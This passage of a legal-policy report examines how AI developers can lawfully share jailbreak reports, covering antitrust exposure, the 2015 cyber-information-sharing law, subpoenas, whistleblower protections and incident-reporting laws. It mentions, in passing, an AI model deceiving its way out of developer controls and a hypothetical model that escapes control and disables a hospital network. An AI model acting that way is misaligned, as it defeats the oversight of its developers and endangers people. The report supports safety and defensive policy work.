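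Neither agency appears to have issued new guidance or a business review letter on AI safety by early December 2026. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Some suggested a business review letter. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

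A letter or guideline would reduce the risk of a government case, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit damages in those suits to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for agreements to slow development. The Act would suit joint research on jailbreaks better than a routine exchange of warnings.

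### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress gave companies firmer protection for one kind of exchange in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which are pieces of information that describe or identify a threat, and "defensive measures" against threats. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the think tank CNAS (2026) and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley, describe its main protections:

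- Companies that exchange this information for cybersecurity purposes are immune from antitrust liability for doing so.
- Companies that follow the Act's rules have protection against lawsuits over the sharing itself. When they share with the federal government, they get the strongest protection by using channels that the Department of Homeland Security has designated.
- Agencies can't release the information in response to freedom-of-information requests or use it against the company in regulatory proceedings.
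- A company that shares information with the government keeps its right to withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

In return, companies must remove personal information that has nothing to do with the threat. The Act's protections expressly exclude price fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans, so they wouldn't help a developer that shared its release date.

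The Act has already lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Wiley describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date, which may have restored protection for the gaps. But a company that shared information in October 2025 couldn't have known that Congress would make the renewal retroactive.

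A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 extended the Act only to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to add a ban on government pressure to restrict speech online. There was no sign of a settlement in late November. If the Act expires again, information that companies shared while it was in force would stay protected, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), but new exchanges would not.

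How much this matters in practice is unclear. About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen of the agency CISA said that sharing between industry and government was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*. Michael Daniel, who runs a threat-sharing group for security companies, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change either, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). But 35 business associations warned Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

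The associations want the Act renewed, so they have a reason to stress the danger, and Andersen had a reason to reassure people. Daniel's account is more persuasive because he supports renewal and still reported little damage. But he was describing established groups whose members already trusted each other. AI developers are newer to sharing, so they may be more like the organisations he thought were holding back.

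### Whether a jailbreak is a cyber threat indicator

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Whether it protects a jailbreak report depends on definitions Congress wrote for ordinary computer systems. One kind of cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe "a method of defeating a security control". The Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information on it. A jailbreak sounds like a method of defeating one, but it may not qualify, because many of a model's safeguards protect people outside the system instead.

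The answer probably varies with what the jailbreak achieves. The assessments in this table are inferences from the Act's wording.

| What the jailbreak gets the model to do | How well it fits the definition |
|---|---|
| Send a user's private emails to an attacker | Well, because it breaches the confidentiality of information on a computer system |
| Write software for attacking a hospital's network | Arguably, because it helps an attack on a computer system, though not the one with the safeguard |
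| Explain how to culture a dangerous virus | Poorly, because the threat isn't to a computer system |

A developer could argue that every jailbreak damages a model's integrity by making it behave in ways its developer meant to prevent. A court might accept this, but the argument would make almost any unwanted answer a cybersecurity matter. Developers would be unwise to rely on it for reports about biological weapons, which are among the most important they could share.

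Distillation may not always count as a cybersecurity threat under the Act, which excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. The exclusion doesn't cover a distiller who uses stolen passwords, but it might cover one who pays for access under its own name and later trains a model on the answers. If that distiller has a business contract, the exclusion might not apply, because it refers to "consumer" terms.

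Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the Act's existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI, but that it would benefit from new ones for things like distillation attacks. The House's defence bill would add a definition of AI, but Congress would also have to specify which attacks on AI models count as threats.

Sharing a report that falls outside the Act isn't illegal, but the sender loses the automatic immunity and has to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement. These probably protect most exchanges of jailbreaks but leave more room for dispute in court. In November, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that experts considered uncertainty about liability a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, Bureaucracy Times reported.

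### ANCHOR-CI

Companies and officials also need to discuss threats in meetings, where the conversation may cover much more than indicators. For years they did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security dismantled in 2025. In 2026 the department set up a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

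The new council lacks the liability protection that companies valued in CIPAC, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among healthcare organisations, said industry leaders had counted on that protection to talk candidly about vulnerabilities.

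Suppose a developer told a meeting of electricity companies and officials that a new jailbreak helped attackers map power grids. The 2015 Act might protect the technical details, but it would be less likely to protect a discussion of how well each company could withstand such an attack or which supplier was to blame. If the Act had lapsed by the day of the meeting, it would protect neither. The developer could still send a written warning through the Forum, but it would reach the other developers, not the electricity companies.

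### What can override a promise of confidentiality

A contract can stop a member from voluntarily sharing a report with outsiders, but it can't override a legal duty to disclose. China's rule on reporting vulnerabilities imposes such a duty, and American and European law impose others. The table lists who can receive the information and what limits further sharing.

| Route | Who may see the information | Protection afterwards |
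|---|---|---|
| Subpoena in a lawsuit | The judge, the other side's lawyers and experts, and possibly the public at a trial | A protective order, if the judge grants one |
| Demand from an agency such as the FTC | The agency's staff, other law enforcers and Congress | Limits on publication, and exemption from freedom-of-information requests |
| Freedom-of-information request | Anyone | Exemptions for confidential business information and for material shared under the 2015 Act |
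| Whistleblower | A regulator, attorney general or lawyer, depending on the law | Protection for the employee against retaliation or a lawsuit, and the recipient's own duties of confidentiality |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may inform the governor, legislature, other state agencies and federal government | Exemption from the state's public records law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | At least the state's general exemptions for trade secrets and commercially damaging information |
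| The EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A legal duty to protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

#### Courts and agencies

In a lawsuit, either side can demand relevant documents, including from companies that aren't parties to the case. The plaintiffs in the pacing suit could ask for messages between the developers or for the Forum's records. The defendants could reply that vulnerability reports are irrelevant to an alleged slowdown, but they couldn't refuse just because they had promised confidentiality. A judge can restrict sensitive documents to the other side's outside lawyers, which would keep A's prompts away from B's sales department. The restriction may not last if the documents become evidence at a public trial.

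A subpoena to the intermediary could reveal more than a subpoena to any member, because the intermediary knows who sent each report. The intermediary can limit this by routinely deleting names once it no longer needs them, but it has to start before it expects a lawsuit, because companies must preserve relevant records from then on.

Confidentiality agreements usually allow a recipient to comply with a legal demand for the information but require it to warn the originator first, so that the originator can object. The Forum hasn't said whether its agreement includes these terms. If the report was anonymous, the intermediary would have to pass the warning on to the originator.

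An agency investigating a company can demand documents without filing a lawsuit. The FTC can't freely publish what it collects, but it can share the material with other enforcers and can't withhold it from Congress. A congressional committee can also issue its own subpoenas and publish what it receives, so a report has less protection in Congress than at the agency.

#### Freedom-of-information requests

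The federal Freedom of Information Act applies only to records that agencies hold, so nobody can use it to obtain a report that one developer sent only to another through the Forum. Journalists and competitors can request the report from a government institute if the developer also sent it there.

The institute can refuse to release the report if it contains confidential business information. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, a company has a good claim to confidentiality if it normally keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same, so it is safer to get that promise in writing. The 2015 Act gives a firmer exemption, but only for reports that qualify as cyber threat indicators or defensive measures.

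#### Whistleblowers

An engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement also has legal protection for reporting some concerns. Under federal trade-secret law, anyone may reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Under California's SB 53, developers can't forbid employees who manage the most serious safety risks from reporting concerns to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law.

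These rules come close to giving engineers an independent channel for reporting a dangerous flaw they think remains unfixed, but they don't generally protect someone who gives the prompts to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

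#### Incident reports

SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. There are four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

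A warning about a jailbreak doesn't meet any of these definitions by itself. If B receives A's prompts and repairs its model, neither company has an incident to report. But B must report a catastrophe that criminals cause by using the same prompts on its model. The report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, so B could comply without including the prompts or mentioning A.

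The definitions are so narrow that even the break-ins of summer 2026 may fall outside them. The published accounts describe no deaths or injuries, so only the rule on deception could apply, and that rule excludes behaviour that a developer designed a test to provoke.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. A state agency may therefore learn about a dangerous capability before the developer's rivals do. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies.

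New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to it.

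A company could have to report one event several times, on different deadlines. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer loses control of a model, the model disables a hospital's network, and a patient dies as a result. If the developer recognises this on the same day and every law applies, it must report to the AI Office by 3 March, to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If it had learned of the underlying flaw from another member of its group, it would have two days to decide how much it could say about that warning. A group should settle in its rules beforehand what members can disclose in such reports.

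### Whether access by authorities deters sharing

The main argument for compulsory access is that members of a voluntary group can leave out whatever they prefer not to discuss. Officials who receive reports from every developer can notice that several incidents have one cause, as they did in the summer of 2026, and warn companies outside the group. They can also act for people who might be harmed but have no seat on the Forum's board. CNAS (2025) argues that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and that the government is trying to catch up. If officials know only what the companies volunteer, they can't check whether the companies have made good decisions.

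Developers worry that a warning they send will later be used as evidence against them. The strength of this objection depends on what the regulator may do with the information. In the earlier example of two developers exchanging reports, each had to give the next round a weight of at least 0.2 if nothing leaked. Suppose each report also has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a regulator. If the regulator keeps it confidential and can't use it as evidence, the damage might be 20, which raises the required weight to 0.3. If the regulator can use it to punish the sender, the damage might be 100, which raises the required weight to 0.7.

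Judging by these numbers, which are invented, legislators could reduce the deterrent without giving up access. They could bar agencies from using a voluntary warning as evidence against its sender, but still let agencies investigate the flaw and any harm by other means. The 2015 Act already does something similar for cyber threats. Extending it to all jailbreaks would cover reports about biological weapons, which now have the weakest claim to its protection.

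Developers would still have to report serious incidents, but they have less reason to object to that. The reporting laws apply whether or not a company belongs to a sharing group, so a company can't avoid them by withholding information from its rivals. A company that acts on a warning may also have fewer incidents to report. None of the three reporting laws appears to require a company to file a report because it received a warning, the kind of requirement the Forum warned against.
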